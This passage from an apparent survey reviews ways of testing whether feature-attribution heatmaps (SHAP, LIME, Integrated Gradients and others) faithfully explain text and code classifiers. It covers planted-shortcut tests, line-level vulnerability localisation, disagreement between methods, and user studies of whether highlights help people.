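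The experiments used two versions of Gemma-2b, a language model with about two billion parameters. One had extra training for each classification task, and the other was a general assistant that follows instructions. An altered text counted as unnatural if the model gave it a lower probability than it gave 99 percent of the originals. For the general version on short film reviews, 93 to 100 percent of the texts with mask or unknown-word symbols and 20 to 81 percent of those with deletions were unnatural by this measure, depending on which attribution method chose the tokens. For texts from the editors, the figure was 1 to 11 percent.

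For the specially trained version, the figure was at most 2.3 percent for every way of replacing tokens. The damaged texts may still have been unfamiliar to it, because such training also makes a model less sensitive to unusual language. But the attribution methods ranked similarly whichever replacement the test used. For the general version, the rankings agreed well only when editors had rewritten the text. Rewriting therefore seems most useful for general-purpose models and less necessary for ordinary classifiers.

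The table gives the average percentage of tokens that the test had to mask to change the label, using the smallest of the three editors. Lower is better, and texts whose label never changed count as 50 percent.

| Attribution method | Short film reviews, trained version | Long film reviews, trained version | News topics, trained version | Short film reviews, general version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
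| Size of the gradient | 33.5 | 29.1 | 42.9 | 41.4 |
| Erasing one token at a time | 35.5 | 32.7 | 42.0 | 40.8 |
| Gradient times embedding | 40.5 | 36.1 | 43.1 | 42.9 |
| Kernel SHAP | 44.1 | 44.0 | 44.0 | 43.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.7 | 43.3 | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| Random | 44.6 | 43.8 | 44.0 | 44.8 |

Scoring tokens by erasing them one at a time did well even though the test rewrote text instead of erasing it, so the method's success in deletion tests is not entirely circular. Kernel SHAP, which also removes tokens, was hardly better than chance on the trained version. Integrated Gradients did equally badly, but it used only five steps between the blank input and the real one, and more steps might have helped. On news topics with the general version, no method consistently beat random scores.

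The edited text reads naturally, but the test's result depends on the editor. An editor allowed to rewrite the adjectives can reverse the label of almost any review, even if the classifier hadn't relied on those words. The test could therefore favour explanations that highlight the words a person would choose. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that the editor may exploit the model's shortcuts, and that rewriting long texts takes a lot of resources.

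### Keeping the same amount of information

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, January 2026) addresses a problem in tests for decoder-only models, which generate text one token at a time and are behind most chatbots. Some of these tests keep each token's embedding with a probability equal to its attribution score, between 0 and 1, and otherwise replace it with zeros, rather than removing a fixed number of tokens. This is meant to use the sizes of the scores as well as their order.

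A method with generally high scores therefore keeps more of the text. On film reviews with the language model Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average, while most of the established methods kept about 20. Because random scores left the model more text, they got a sufficiency of 0.132, compared with 0.089 for the best established method (higher is better in this version of the measure).

Huang and Chan choose a target share $\pi$ and raise all of a method's $m$ scores to the same power $\alpha$, so that their average equals the target:

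$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01 have an average of 0.29. For a target average of 0.45, the exponent $\alpha$ is one half, and the scores become 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Their order stays the same, and every method keeps the same expected number of tokens. The test repeats this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and summarises the results as the area under a curve.

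With Llama and a second model, Mistral, random scores lost their lead and came last for sufficiency on average. But the other methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the information. Huang and Chan are unsure whether the models need that much context or the methods rank the most important tokens in the wrong order.

The paper's own attribution method, Grad-ELLM, had the highest average comprehensiveness on both models. On one model, it averaged 0.919 and the runner-up 0.887. That lead comes entirely from BoolQ, where Grad-ELLM scored 2.398, while no score on the other four datasets was above 0.82. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM would average 0.55 and plain attention weights 0.57. On the other model, Grad-ELLM averaged 0.520 and the runner-up 0.517, while random scores averaged 0.499, better than two of the gradient methods.

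Equal amounts of information make the comparison fairer, but the test then evaluates altered scores rather than those a heatmap would show. Since all scores must lie between 0 and 1, the test also can't show whether a token counted for or against the output. It requires access to the embeddings, and an input with some embeddings set to zero is still unlike ordinary text.

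## Checking explanations against known answers

Deletion tests measure how a classifier reacts when tokens are removed, but they have no right answer to compare an explanation with. Some researchers therefore fix an answer in advance and check whether the highlighted tokens match it. As answers, they have used the words that people give as reasons, cues planted in the training data and, for code, lines known to contain a flaw. Only with planted cues can they clearly show that an explanation is wrong.

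### Words that people mark

For the ERASER datasets, annotators marked the passages, called rationales, that justified each label. Suppose an annotator marks "acting is superb" in "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", while leave-one-out scores "superb" and "but" highest. One of the two highlighted words is in the rationale (precision 1/2), and one of the three marked words is highlighted (recall 1/3). The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.4. Intersection over union, the overlap measure used to test Robin, is 1/4 (one shared word out of four). *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) describes a version that counts a match only above a threshold such as 50 percent, so this explanation would fail. It criticises such measures for ignoring degrees of importance and for failing to match words that mean the same. The area under the precision–recall curve needs no threshold because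 it uses the order of all the scores.

A faithful explanation can fail such a comparison, as "Posting" showed in the newsgroup example. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) points out that a model might get high accuracy from small grammatical habits that no annotator would mark. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) gives the example of classifiers that should recognise the structure of an argument but learn the vocabulary of particular topics instead. Low agreement can therefore mean either that the explanation is wrong or that the model relies on different words than people do. This helps explain why, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes, methods that do well on tests of the model's behaviour often fail to find the words annotators marked.

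Labels produced by software have the same problem as labels from human annotators. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) tests attributions for language models with up to 70 billion parameters, counting as correct the tokens that both GPT-4o and GPT-5 marked as relevant. An audit found these labels to be of high quality, but even perfect labels would only identify the words that support an answer, which may differ from the words the tested model used.

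Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, takes reference words from simple linear classifiers and checks whether DeepSeek-R1, a large language model, mentions them in its written explanations of its answers. A test on news articles suggests that DeepSeek-R1 hardly depended on those words. Its accuracy was 84.8 percent with the words that most supported the label removed, and 85.4 percent with random words removed. Patil therefore describes the method as comparing the explanations with outside evidence, not with the model's own reasoning.

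### Where programmers look

For code, researchers can also record which parts of a program people look at. In *Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?*, Li, McMillan and colleagues (2024) used eye-tracking data from 27 programmers who wrote summaries of 68 Java methods. Six language models, including GPT-4 and Code Llama, summarised the same methods. The researchers used SHAP to score each code token by how strongly its presence affected the words of the summary, regardless of whether the effect was positive or negative. They then ranked the tokens by score and compared the ranking with how often and how long the programmers looked at each token.

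For any pairing of a model with a gaze measure, at most 22 percent of the methods showed a statistically significant correlation, and about 5 percent would do so by chance. Some of these correlations were positive and others negative, with most coefficients near 0.5 or −0.5. The models relied more than people did on comments, return values and assignments, and less on method calls. Agreement with programmers also did not correlate significantly with an expert's ratings of the summaries for accuracy, completeness, conciseness or readability.

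Li and colleagues offer three possible explanations: SHAP may be the wrong tool for this task, a reliable comparison may need access to the models' internal values, or models and people may process code differently. The experiment cannot distinguish between these. Any two models agreed on 85 percent of the methods, which the researchers attribute to the models' shared transformer architecture, but using SHAP for all six could also have contributed. Earlier studies found some overlap between attention weights and programmers' gaze when the task was answering questions or repairing bugs, so the result also depends on the task.

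Gaze is a weaker standard than a rationale, because programmers don't mark the code they look at as a reason for anything. *EyeLayer* (2026), which uses gaze data to guide a language model's summaries, assumes that the length of a fixation reflects the time needed for mental processing. A programmer may understand a method from a glance at a comment and then spend ten seconds on a confusing loop that adds nothing to the summary. If a model relied on the comment, its SHAP scores would not match the gaze data, though nothing would be wrong with the model or with SHAP.

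### Planting a shortcut

Different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same decision. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film-review example in which one gradient method gives "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, LIME and another gradient method give it the lowest, and Integrated Gradients gives it a middling one. A developer who suspects that the classifier reacts to actors' names would not know which method to trust.

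Bastings and colleagues therefore train a model whose reasons they know:

1. Choose a simple rule, such as "the label is 0 if the text contains the made-up word `#0`, and 1 if it contains `#1`".
2. Copy some real training texts, insert the made-up words at random positions and set the labels by the rule. These copies add 20 percent to the training data.
3. Train one model on the enlarged data and another on the original data.
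4. Test both on new texts that all contain the shortcut.
5. Score the tokens in these texts with each attribution method, and count how often the planted words come out on top.

Step 4 provides the known answer. The rule sets the labels regardless of the text's meaning, so a model that has never seen the made-up words can do no better than chance. The models trained on the original data got 50 percent right, while those trained on the enlarged data got at least 99.7 percent. Their accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points, so they had also learned the real task.

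Besides the single word, the researchers planted two rules that need a pair of words. In one, `#0` and `#1` count only if a third made-up word is also present. In the other, both are present and their order decides the label. They also put single words from these pairs into ordinary training texts without changing the labels, so the model would learn to ignore them when they occur alone.

The table shows the average share of planted words among the top-ranked tokens, counting only the top token for the single word and the top two for the pairs. Each cell gives the result for short film reviews, then for long ones. The LSTM is a type of recurrent network.

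| Model and method | Single word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, size of the gradient | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.87 | 1.00 / 0.96 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.88 / 0.77 | 0.77 / 0.71 |
| BERT, Integrated Gradients from mask symbols | 0.71 / 0.99 | 0.58 / 0.62 | 0.71 / 0.61 |
| BERT, gradient times embedding | 0.29 / 0.59 | 0.58 / 0.35 | 0.31 / 0.50 |
| LSTM, size of the gradient | 0.95 / 1.00 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.51 / 0.52 |
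| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.84 / 0.66 | 0.85 / 0.80 |
| LSTM, gradient times embedding | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.76 / 0.35 | 0.92 / 0.81 |

The method that worked best on BERT found only half of the paired words in the LSTM. LIME was the most dependable across the two models. It almost always found a single planted word, but it missed about a quarter of the paired words in BERT.

Small settings mattered as much as the choice of method. A gradient has one value for each dimension of a token's embedding, and software has to reduce these to one number. Using the gradient's length gave the near-perfect results in the first row, while averaging the values, which lets positive and negative ones cancel out, gave about 0.4. On long reviews with an ordered pair, LIME scored 0.44 with 100 damaged copies, 0.70 with 1,000 and 0.71 with 3,000.

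The replacement function also changed LIME's results. For the word in context in short reviews, LIME scored 0.88 with BERT's unknown-word symbol and 0.62 with the mask symbol. Deletion was worse than either on average across the tests. The researchers suspect that BERT handles the unknown-word symbol better because that symbol also appears during training on the classification task. Hase and colleagues had recommended the mask symbol because it reduced accuracy only slightly, but this result suggests that a small loss of accuracy does not guarantee good scores.

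### Forcing the model to rely on the cue

A planted cue can serve as the known answer only if the model depends on it. Zhou and colleagues found that a published test using pictures of dogs and birds did not ensure this. Its designers had given each animal its own background and assumed that the model used only the background. But a model trained on those pictures could classify images showing only the animal, only the background, or both, so no one could say which part an explanation should highlight.

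Their remedy is to weaken the original evidence by changing labels at random. If each label in a two-class dataset stays the same with probability $r$ and flips otherwise, then no model can expect to exceed an accuracy of

$$p^* = \max(r, 1-r)$$

without the planted cue. With $r = 0.5$, the text itself says nothing about the label, and a model with 97 percent accuracy must be using the cue.

They tried this on beer reviews with random labels. They changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. A recurrent network with attention then classified over 97 percent of the test reviews correctly. Its attention should have been concentrated on the articles, but they received only 8.6 percent of the total weight, barely more than their 7.9 percent share of the words. The average over 11 training runs was 10.3 percent. This is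 strong evidence against treating attention as a measure of importance, at least in this kind of network, and it supports Bastings and Filippova's objection to attention scores.

Rationale models did much better, and almost all of them selected the articles. In these models, one part selects words and another classifies the text from those words alone. In a harder version of the test, the articles in one half of each review matched the label and those in the other half were random. The models then often selected random articles as well, which would lead a reader to think that those articles affected the decision.

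Zhou and colleagues tested LIME and SHAP only on images, with artefacts such as watermarks, blurring and changes of brightness. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69 percent of its total score on the altered region, which covered 40 percent of the image. Nearly all of the score should have been there. The methods were often better at showing that a watermark was present than that its absence had led to the other class. The researchers point out that a perturbation method can hide an existing watermark more easily than it can add a missing one. Methods that score words by deleting them have the same limitation.

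### From planted cues to natural ones

If a method fails to highlight a planted cue that the model has been shown to need, the method is wrong about that model. When an explanation merely disagrees with people's choice of important words, the model might have used other words, but that defence doesn't apply here because the model is known to need the cue. Highlighting the cue is weaker evidence in the method's favour, because planted cues are unusually easy to find.

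`#0` is a new word that determines the label every time, whereas a natural shortcut usually competes with other evidence and may involve ordinary words. Bastings and colleagues cite findings that BERT models trained on film reviews largely ignore the rest of the text if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". The "3" means little without the "10", and both numbers can occur elsewhere in the review for other reasons. A method that finds single words reliably can do much worse when a rule involves more than one word. In the table, gradient times embedding found the single word every time for the LSTM on long reviews, but only 35 percent of the words that depend on context.

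When a shortcut is only partial, the right score is no longer clear. In the image tests, Zhou and colleagues also kept some of the original labels, so the model could use both the picture and the planted artefact. If 80 percent of the labels stay the same, the artefact's fair share of a near-perfect classifier's accuracy, calculated as a Shapley value, can be anything from 0.7 to 1. Many of the maps still fell outside the permitted range. SHAP also gave watermarks higher scores when they were easier to see, although developers need the most help with the ones they would overlook.

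In the text experiments, Bastings and colleagues trained each model only once, on English texts sorted into two classes, and planted only words as cues. Their ranking of methods may not hold for a language model with billions of parameters, or even for a second training run of the same network. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test their chosen method before explaining a model, instead of relying on a general ranking. Developers would train a version of the model that is sure to use a known cue, then check that the method highlights it. A method that fails this test is unsuitable, but one that passes may still miss subtler cues.

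### Lines with known flaws

Vulnerability databases offer an answer that nobody had to plant, because they record which lines of a function were flawed. *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, by Pintore and colleagues, compares these lines with the ones an attribution method highlights. Their measure, Detection Alignment, adds up the token scores on each line and rescales the totals to between 0 and 1. If $r_l$ is the result for line $l$, and $g_l$ is 1 for a flawed line and 0 for any other, then

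$$\text{DA} = \frac{\sum_l \min(r_l, g_l)}{\sum_l \max(r_l, g_l)}$$

This is intersection over union, except that a line can belong partly to the explanation. The score is 1 when every flawed line has full relevance and every other line has none.

The researchers trained three transformers, CodeBERT, LineVul and a small version of CodeT5, on each of three collections of C and C++ functions. They tested every trained model on BigVul, which has flawed lines marked. They scored the tokens by first-layer attention, last-layer attention, Integrated Gradients and AttnLRP, which passes the output score backwards through the network layer by layer. F1 measures how well a model tells vulnerable functions from safe ones.

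| Training data | Model | F1 | Detection Alignment, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | CodeBERT | 0.40 | 0.094–0.124 |
| BigVul | LineVul | 0.91 | 0.085–0.121 |
| BigVul | CodeT5 | 0.93 | 0.078–0.122 |
| Devign | CodeBERT | 0.13 | 0.101–0.118 |
| Devign | LineVul | 0.11 | 0.091–0.128 |
| Devign | CodeT5 | 0.10 | 0.092–0.138 |
| PrimeVul | CodeBERT | 0.17 | 0.00002–0.0001 |
| PrimeVul | CodeT5 | 0.29 | 0.005–0.011 |

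LineVul trained on PrimeVul did not work well enough to include. Pintore and colleagues conclude that even the accurate detectors mostly base their correct warnings on lines that are not vulnerable.

Their main example is a function called `path_name`. According to BigVul, the flaw is on line 14, where `strcpy` copies a string without checking that it fits. CodeBERT trained on Devign correctly flagged the function, but the highest relevance went to five other lines, including one that calls `memcpy`, another copying function. Among Devign's vulnerable functions, 766 contain `memcpy` and only 36 contain `strcpy`, so the model may have learned to associate `memcpy` with vulnerability. This is a reasonable suspicion, but the counts don't cover safe functions, and if `memcpy` is just as common in those, it doesn't help the model tell the two apart.

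### Why alignment is low

An alignment of 0.12 is less poor than it sounds, because the faint colours on the other lines add up. If a 20-line function has one flawed line with a relevance of 1.0 and every other line has 0.2, a reader would find the flaw at once, yet the alignment is only $1/(1 + 19 \times 0.2) = 0.21$. In `path_name`, the flawed line had a relevance of 0.35 and the alignment was 0.042. Giving that line full relevance, with the others unchanged, would have raised the alignment to only 0.12.

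The paper reports no random baseline. If relevance were spread at random between 0 and 1, a function with $L$ lines, $g$ of them flawed, would have an alignment of roughly $g/(L+g)$. That is 0.05 for one flawed line in 20 and 0.13 for three, so LineVul's 0.12 could be better or worse than chance, depending on how many lines in the test functions are flawed. By contrast, *ICE* (2026) compared deletion tests of attributions for large language models with randomised baselines, and classed 18 of 56 English configurations as "anti-faithful".

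The models trained on Devign did hardly better than a program that flagged every function, which would have an F1 of 0.11 because about 5.6 percent of the test functions are vulnerable. Yet their alignment is about the same as that of the models with an F1 above 0.9. Either the accurate detectors learned almost nothing about where flaws are, or the alignment measure is poor at detecting what they learned.

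Missed vulnerabilities count as zero, so the alignment score mixes the ability to detect a flaw with the ability to locate it. This makes little difference for LineVul trained on BigVul. Its F1 of 0.91 means it found at least 83 percent of the vulnerable functions, so its alignment on those is at most 0.145. For CodeBERT, with an F1 of 0.40, alignment on the flagged functions could be up to four times the figure in the table. Missed functions alone cannot explain the near-zero result for CodeBERT trained on PrimeVul, because it must have flagged at least 9 percent of the vulnerable functions, and its first-layer alignment on those was below 0.0005.

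The attribution methods may also be at fault. In the planted-shortcut tests on BERT, Integrated Gradients with padding symbols as its starting point found the single planted word in only 21 to 28 percent of long film reviews. CodeBERT has the same architecture, so a low score on a flawed line is weak evidence that CodeBERT ignored it. According to *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, even a score of zero from methods such as Integrated Gradients does not in general mean that the output is insensitive to a feature. Adding up token scores also favours long lines, and one of the five highest-scoring lines in `path_name` is the long line that declares the function. *Beyond Fidelity* (2024) found that most explanation techniques struggled to locate vulnerable statements, and attributed this partly to their tendency to pick up irrelevant features. It also found that irrelevant changes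 to the code could reverse the detectors' predictions.

Results other than the alignment scores give better evidence that the detectors rely on the wrong features. In *Learning-based Models for Vulnerability Detection*, Ni, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained and tested LineVul on MegaVul, a newer and larger collection, and its F1 was only 0.195. They also describe defects in BigVul, such as incomplete functions and functions wrongly merged into one. A detector that had learned what makes code unsafe should not do so much worse on a cleaner collection, so peculiarities of BigVul probably account for a good deal of the 0.91. The models also read only the first 510 tokens of a function, and 426 of the 1,055 vulnerable test functions were longer than that. Where the flaw lay beyond that point, the model must have based any correct warning on something else.

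It is therefore credible that these detectors often use shortcuts, but Detection Alignment adds little evidence for this. The measure would be more informative if it ignored the small relevance scores of unimportant lines, left out functions the detectors missed, and were reported alongside random scores. Testing each of the four attribution methods beforehand on a planted cue would also help.

### What counts as the flawed line

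All such comparisons assume that a flaw has a definite location. Suppose a program reserves too little memory on line 3 and writes past the end of it on line 9. *Unintentional Security Flaws in Code* (Islam, Bethany and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the line where a program fails from the root cause, which typically lies earlier. For this reason, *SliceLocator* (2024) reports separate measures for the lines that trigger a vulnerability and for the lines that a repair would change. An explanation that highlights line 3 would fail on the first measure and succeed on the second.

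Sometimes the flaw is a missing piece of code. *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (Trad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) discusses a real vulnerability in QEMU, software that imitates a computer, where a function reads `edid_blob[s->reg]` without checking that the index is within range. That line is dangerous only if no check comes before it. A heatmap cannot colour the missing check, so labelling the line that reads the data is a convention.

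There is some evidence that language models detect flaws from such absences. *Dissecting the Black Box* (2026) traced the internal computations of Gemma-2-2b, a model with about two billion parameters, on 472 pieces of C and C++ code. It found that the model mainly recognised safe coding patterns and called code vulnerable when it found none. If other detectors work like this, the flawed line may have no token that pushes the prediction towards "vulnerable", and low alignment would be the correct result for a model with a sensible strategy. But the finding concerns one small model and may not apply to LineVul or CodeBERT.

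Recent tests of larger models check the reason as well as the location. *SBVUL* (2026) has a language model name the vulnerable statement and explain the problem, and a second model checks the explanation against a verified one. At the level of whole functions, a warning counts as correct if the reason is right, whichever line it names, so a detector is not penalised for naming the cause instead of the symptom. However, an explanation can be accurate about the code without describing how the model reached its verdict, so the test does not show whether the model used the reason it gave.

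*SBVUL* also runs the detector on the repaired version of each function, which is a more direct check than any heatmap. If the detector still raises the same alarm, the flaw was not necessary for it, whichever words the heatmap coloured. If the alarm stops, the detector responded to something in the repair, which could still be a superficial feature such as an extra `if`. Adding an irrelevant `if` to the flawed version and rerunning the detector would test that possibility.

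## What people do with highlighted text and code

None of the tests so far measured whether a heatmap helps the person who reads it. *More Questions than Answers?* (Suh, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened when a team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, had to consider this while adding highlights to a tool for cybersecurity analysts.

### Analysts and a classifier of Python files

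The classifier is a neural network that reads a Python file and predicts whether the code implements machine learning. It also gives a probability for specific types of machine learning, such as a decision tree or linear regression. It is meant to help analysts find code that may need extra testing. The team, which had not built the classifier, had to find out whether standard explanation methods could make its predictions understandable. The tool showed a table of probabilities, and then each file with words highlighted according to SHAP and LIME.

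The highlights helped users notice odd behaviour in the classifier. One user asked whether it should really be using words like `def` or `print`, which was a good question because almost every Python program that defines a function contains `def`. The highlights also gave analysts with little knowledge of AI something specific to discuss with the developers. Users and stakeholders found it helpful to have any explanation at all, and having one made them more confident about using AI, though this is a benefit only if the confidence is justified.

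The biggest problem was that SHAP sometimes marked a token as strong evidence for machine learning while LIME marked it as strong evidence against. The two methods weight the altered copies of a file differently, which can reverse a token's sign, so such a conflict need not be a software error. The team had included both methods partly as a safeguard, hoping that together they would be more reliable. Instead, the conflicts confused users, and Suh and colleagues suspect that they can also make people distrust the classifier.

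Both analysts and developers also confused the explanation with the classifier. Even after the team explained the difference, analysts tended to expect SHAP and LIME to retrain the classifier and correct its mistakes. Checking the highlighted tokens in every file was a burden, and analysts wanted a higher-level summary that would not interrupt their work.

The classifier gave `uses_np_no_ml.py`, one of the files in the probability table, an 87.4 percent probability of implementing machine learning. Judging by its name, this is a test file that uses NumPy, a library for numerical calculation, but contains no machine learning. If so, the classifier was wrong, though the paper doesn't discuss the score. Suh and colleagues mention `numpy` as a keyword the classifier used to recognise machine learning, which could explain the mistake. Another file, `concealed_linr.py`, presumably hides a linear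 regression, but the classifier gave that type only 14.1 percent and "neural network" 41.7 percent.

The paper informally reports early impressions from repeated demonstrations. The team had not yet done a formal evaluation, and the paper does not report how many people took part or whether they classified files more accurately with the highlights. It is useful for identifying problems, but it can't show how common they are.

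### How often explanation methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against the same refusal in another.

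The interviewees cared most about which features ranked highest, their order and the signs of their scores. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The example below applies them to two invented explanations of the SQL injection warning. The first ranks `+`, `execute`, `int` and `str` highest, with a negative score for `int`. The second ranks `execute`, `+`, `int` and `request` highest, and all its scores are positive.

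| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Tokens in both top-four lists | 3/4 |
| Rank agreement | Tokens in the same place in both lists | 1/4 |
| Sign agreement | Tokens in both lists with the same sign | 2/4 |
| Signed rank agreement | Tokens with the same place and the same sign | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of chosen tokens in the same order | 2/3 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the order of chosen tokens, from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |

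The last two rows compare only `+`, `execute` and `int`, which a user might have chosen because they matter for the task. The same two explanations can therefore agree on three quarters of the tokens or on none, depending on the measure.

Krishna and colleagues trained a recurrent network to sort news articles into four topics. They compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on the 11 highest-scoring words, a quarter of an average article. Rank agreement and signed rank agreement were below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Across all words, LIME's rankings correlated with those of other methods at about 0.4 to 0.6, but Kernel SHAP's did so at only 0.2 to 0.4. They used enough samples that random variation between runs should explain little of the disagreement.

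The paper describes a rank agreement below 0.1 as disagreement about more than 90 percent of the top features, which overstates the problem. Moving one word from the bottom of a list to the top shifts every other word down a place, so rank agreement falls to zero even though both lists contain the same words. For comparison, two random rankings of 44 words would have a rank agreement of about 0.02 and a feature agreement of 0.25. The paper's highest reported feature agreement for text is 0.61, between two closely related gradient methods.

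Using fewer, larger features might reduce the disagreement between methods. On images divided into large patches, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90. This could be a reason to score statements instead of tokens in source code, although the experiment did not test that. But having few features does not guarantee agreement. With a neural network that predicted the risk of reoffending from only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants.

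### Choosing between explanations

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people, about half from universities and half from industry, pairs of explanations from that seven-feature model. When participants saw a disagreement, they could choose one explanation or answer that it depended. They chose Kernel SHAP in 67 percent of the cases where it was an option, and gradient times input in 7 percent.

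The participants' reasons had little to do with the model. In a third of the answers, they cited a method's theory, stability or publication date, and in about another third they said that one explanation fitted their intuition better. In another 23 percent, they preferred LIME or SHAP because the data came in a table. Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations over faithful ones, and would have led the developers of the newsgroup classifier to reject the correct finding that "Posting" mattered.

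Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five described no way to resolve the conflict, and two proposed measuring how faithful each explanation was. The paper's statement that 86 percent used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do therefore refers to 12 people. Measuring faithfulness is the most sensible of these responses, but the user must then choose a measure. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* notes that there are so many measures that users are still unsure how to proceed.

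Averaging explanations from different methods may combine scores that measure different things. In "not bad", the leave-one-out score of "bad" is +0.30 and its Shapley value is −0.05. The first is the effect of deleting the word and the second is its average effect over all orders of adding the words, so their average, +0.125, measures neither. The scales can also differ, for instance when one method explains probabilities and another explains logits. Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 24 said that scores from different methods were not directly comparable.

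Even if the scores are rescaled first, averaging can hide disagreement between methods. If SHAP gives `numpy` a score of +0.4 and LIME gives it −0.4, the average is zero, so the token has no colour and looks the same as one that both methods score at zero. The choice of methods can also bias the average. Four gradient methods that tend to give similar scores would outweigh LIME and SHAP, even if all four were wrong in the same way.

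Averaging heatmaps makes more sense across runs of the same method with different random seeds than across different methods, because those runs estimate the same quantity. When different methods disagree, a direct test, such as renaming a suspect variable throughout the file, usually gives a clearer answer than a third heatmap.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead proposes training the classifier with agreement between explanation methods as one of the goals, so that developers can control how much disagreement they accept. This could suit a classifier still in development, but it would not explain one already in use. Agreement between two methods also does not prove that either is faithful.

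### Can people predict or manipulate the classifier?

If highlights help people understand a classifier, people who have seen them should be better at predicting what it will do. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested this with classifiers that distinguish genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People are right about 60 percent of the time on this task, compared with 89.8 percent for the BERT classifier, so the participants had few firm ideas of their own about which words should matter.

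The study had 173 crowd workers, about 25 in each group. They guessed the classifier's answer for each review, then had three minutes to edit the text to change that answer. They could remove irrelevant details or rephrase sentences, but not change the experience the reviewer described. During 20 practice reviews, most groups saw highlights that updated as they typed. The 10 test reviews had no highlights, so the test measured what people had learned.

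Besides LIME and Integrated Gradients, the researchers tried a linear "student" model. They collected about 13,700 more hotel reviews, recorded BERT's predictions and trained the student to reproduce them, which it did for 88 percent of the reviews. One group saw highlights based on the student's coefficients. Another group saw the same highlights and a list of the 20 words that the student associated most strongly with each class.

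| Help during practice (BERT classifier) | Correct guesses of its answer (%) | Answers changed in practice (%) | Answers changed in the test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1 | 15.0 | 12.4 |
| LIME | 56.4 | 14.4 | 7.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 56.6 | 23.6 | 13.6 |
| Linear student | 60.5 | 32.2 | 21.3 |
| Linear student and word lists | 55.7 | 40.6 | 31.6 |

No form of help significantly improved the guesses. Earlier experiments had produced similar null results, but these participants had more opportunity to learn because they could also edit a review and see the new result at once.

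Editing produced more positive results. Integrated Gradients helped while the highlights were visible, but not in the test. The linear student with word lists helped in both phases, and participants who had used it changed more than twice as many answers in the test as those without help. Without the word lists, the student's advantage in the test was not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

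Participants followed LIME's highlighting. The first word they replaced in a review was in the most highlighted fifth of the text 67 percent of the time. But changing those words reduced the classifier's confidence less than changing words highlighted by Integrated Gradients or the student did, so people can evidently follow a heatmap closely without benefiting from it.

Unlike a heatmap of a single text, the word lists can suggest words to add as well as words to remove, and about 18 percent of the insertions in the test contained a word from the lists. The lists also describe the classifier's behaviour over thousands of reviews, so they are more likely than a heatmap to apply to a new review. This fits the complaint of the analysts at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, who wanted to know how their classifier would handle new data.

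Arora and colleagues also tested a linear classifier. The highlights showed its exact coefficients, but were of little use to people once removed. During practice, participants with highlights changed 36.7 percent of the classifier's answers, compared with 8.2 percent for those without. In the test, which had no highlights, the figures were 16.0 and 15.0 percent. The classifier's average confidence fell by 8.9 points in the test for people who had practised with highlights, and by 5.9 points for those who had practised without them. The paper's text reports this difference as significant at the 5 percent level, but its table of estimated effects supports only the 10 percent level.

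### Do highlights lead to better decisions?

Most users care more about making the right decision than about predicting what the classifier will do. Several early studies found that people decided more accurately when a classifier explained its advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists one in which people identified fake hotel reviews with 51.1 percent accuracy alone and 74.6 percent with help from a classifier and its explanations. The classifier alone reached 87.0 percent, so people may have improved simply by following it more often, and they would have done better still by always following it.

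Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the classifier did about equally well, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. About 100 crowd workers in each group judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive. A version of RoBERTa gave advice that was right for 42 of the 50 reviews, and LIME supplied the highlights. The comparison group saw the same advice and the classifier's confidence but no highlights, which is a fairer test of highlights than comparing them with no help at all.

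For beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the classifier 84 percent. People who saw its advice and confidence reached 89 percent, better than either alone. With highlights for the predicted class, they reached 88 percent, which was not a significant difference. The results for book reviews were similar. Highlights that one of the researchers had selected by hand did not significantly improve on LIME's. More convincing highlights therefore don't guarantee better decisions, though more faithful ones might still help.

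The averages combine two opposite effects. For beer reviews, highlights made people more accurate when the classifier was right and less accurate when it was wrong. If highlights raised accuracy by 2 percentage points on the 42 reviews with correct advice and lowered it by 10 points on the other 8, the overall gain would be only 0.08 points, even though people had become noticeably worse at catching the classifier's errors. That trade-off could be harmful in a security tool, where one missed flaw can do more damage than many false alarms.

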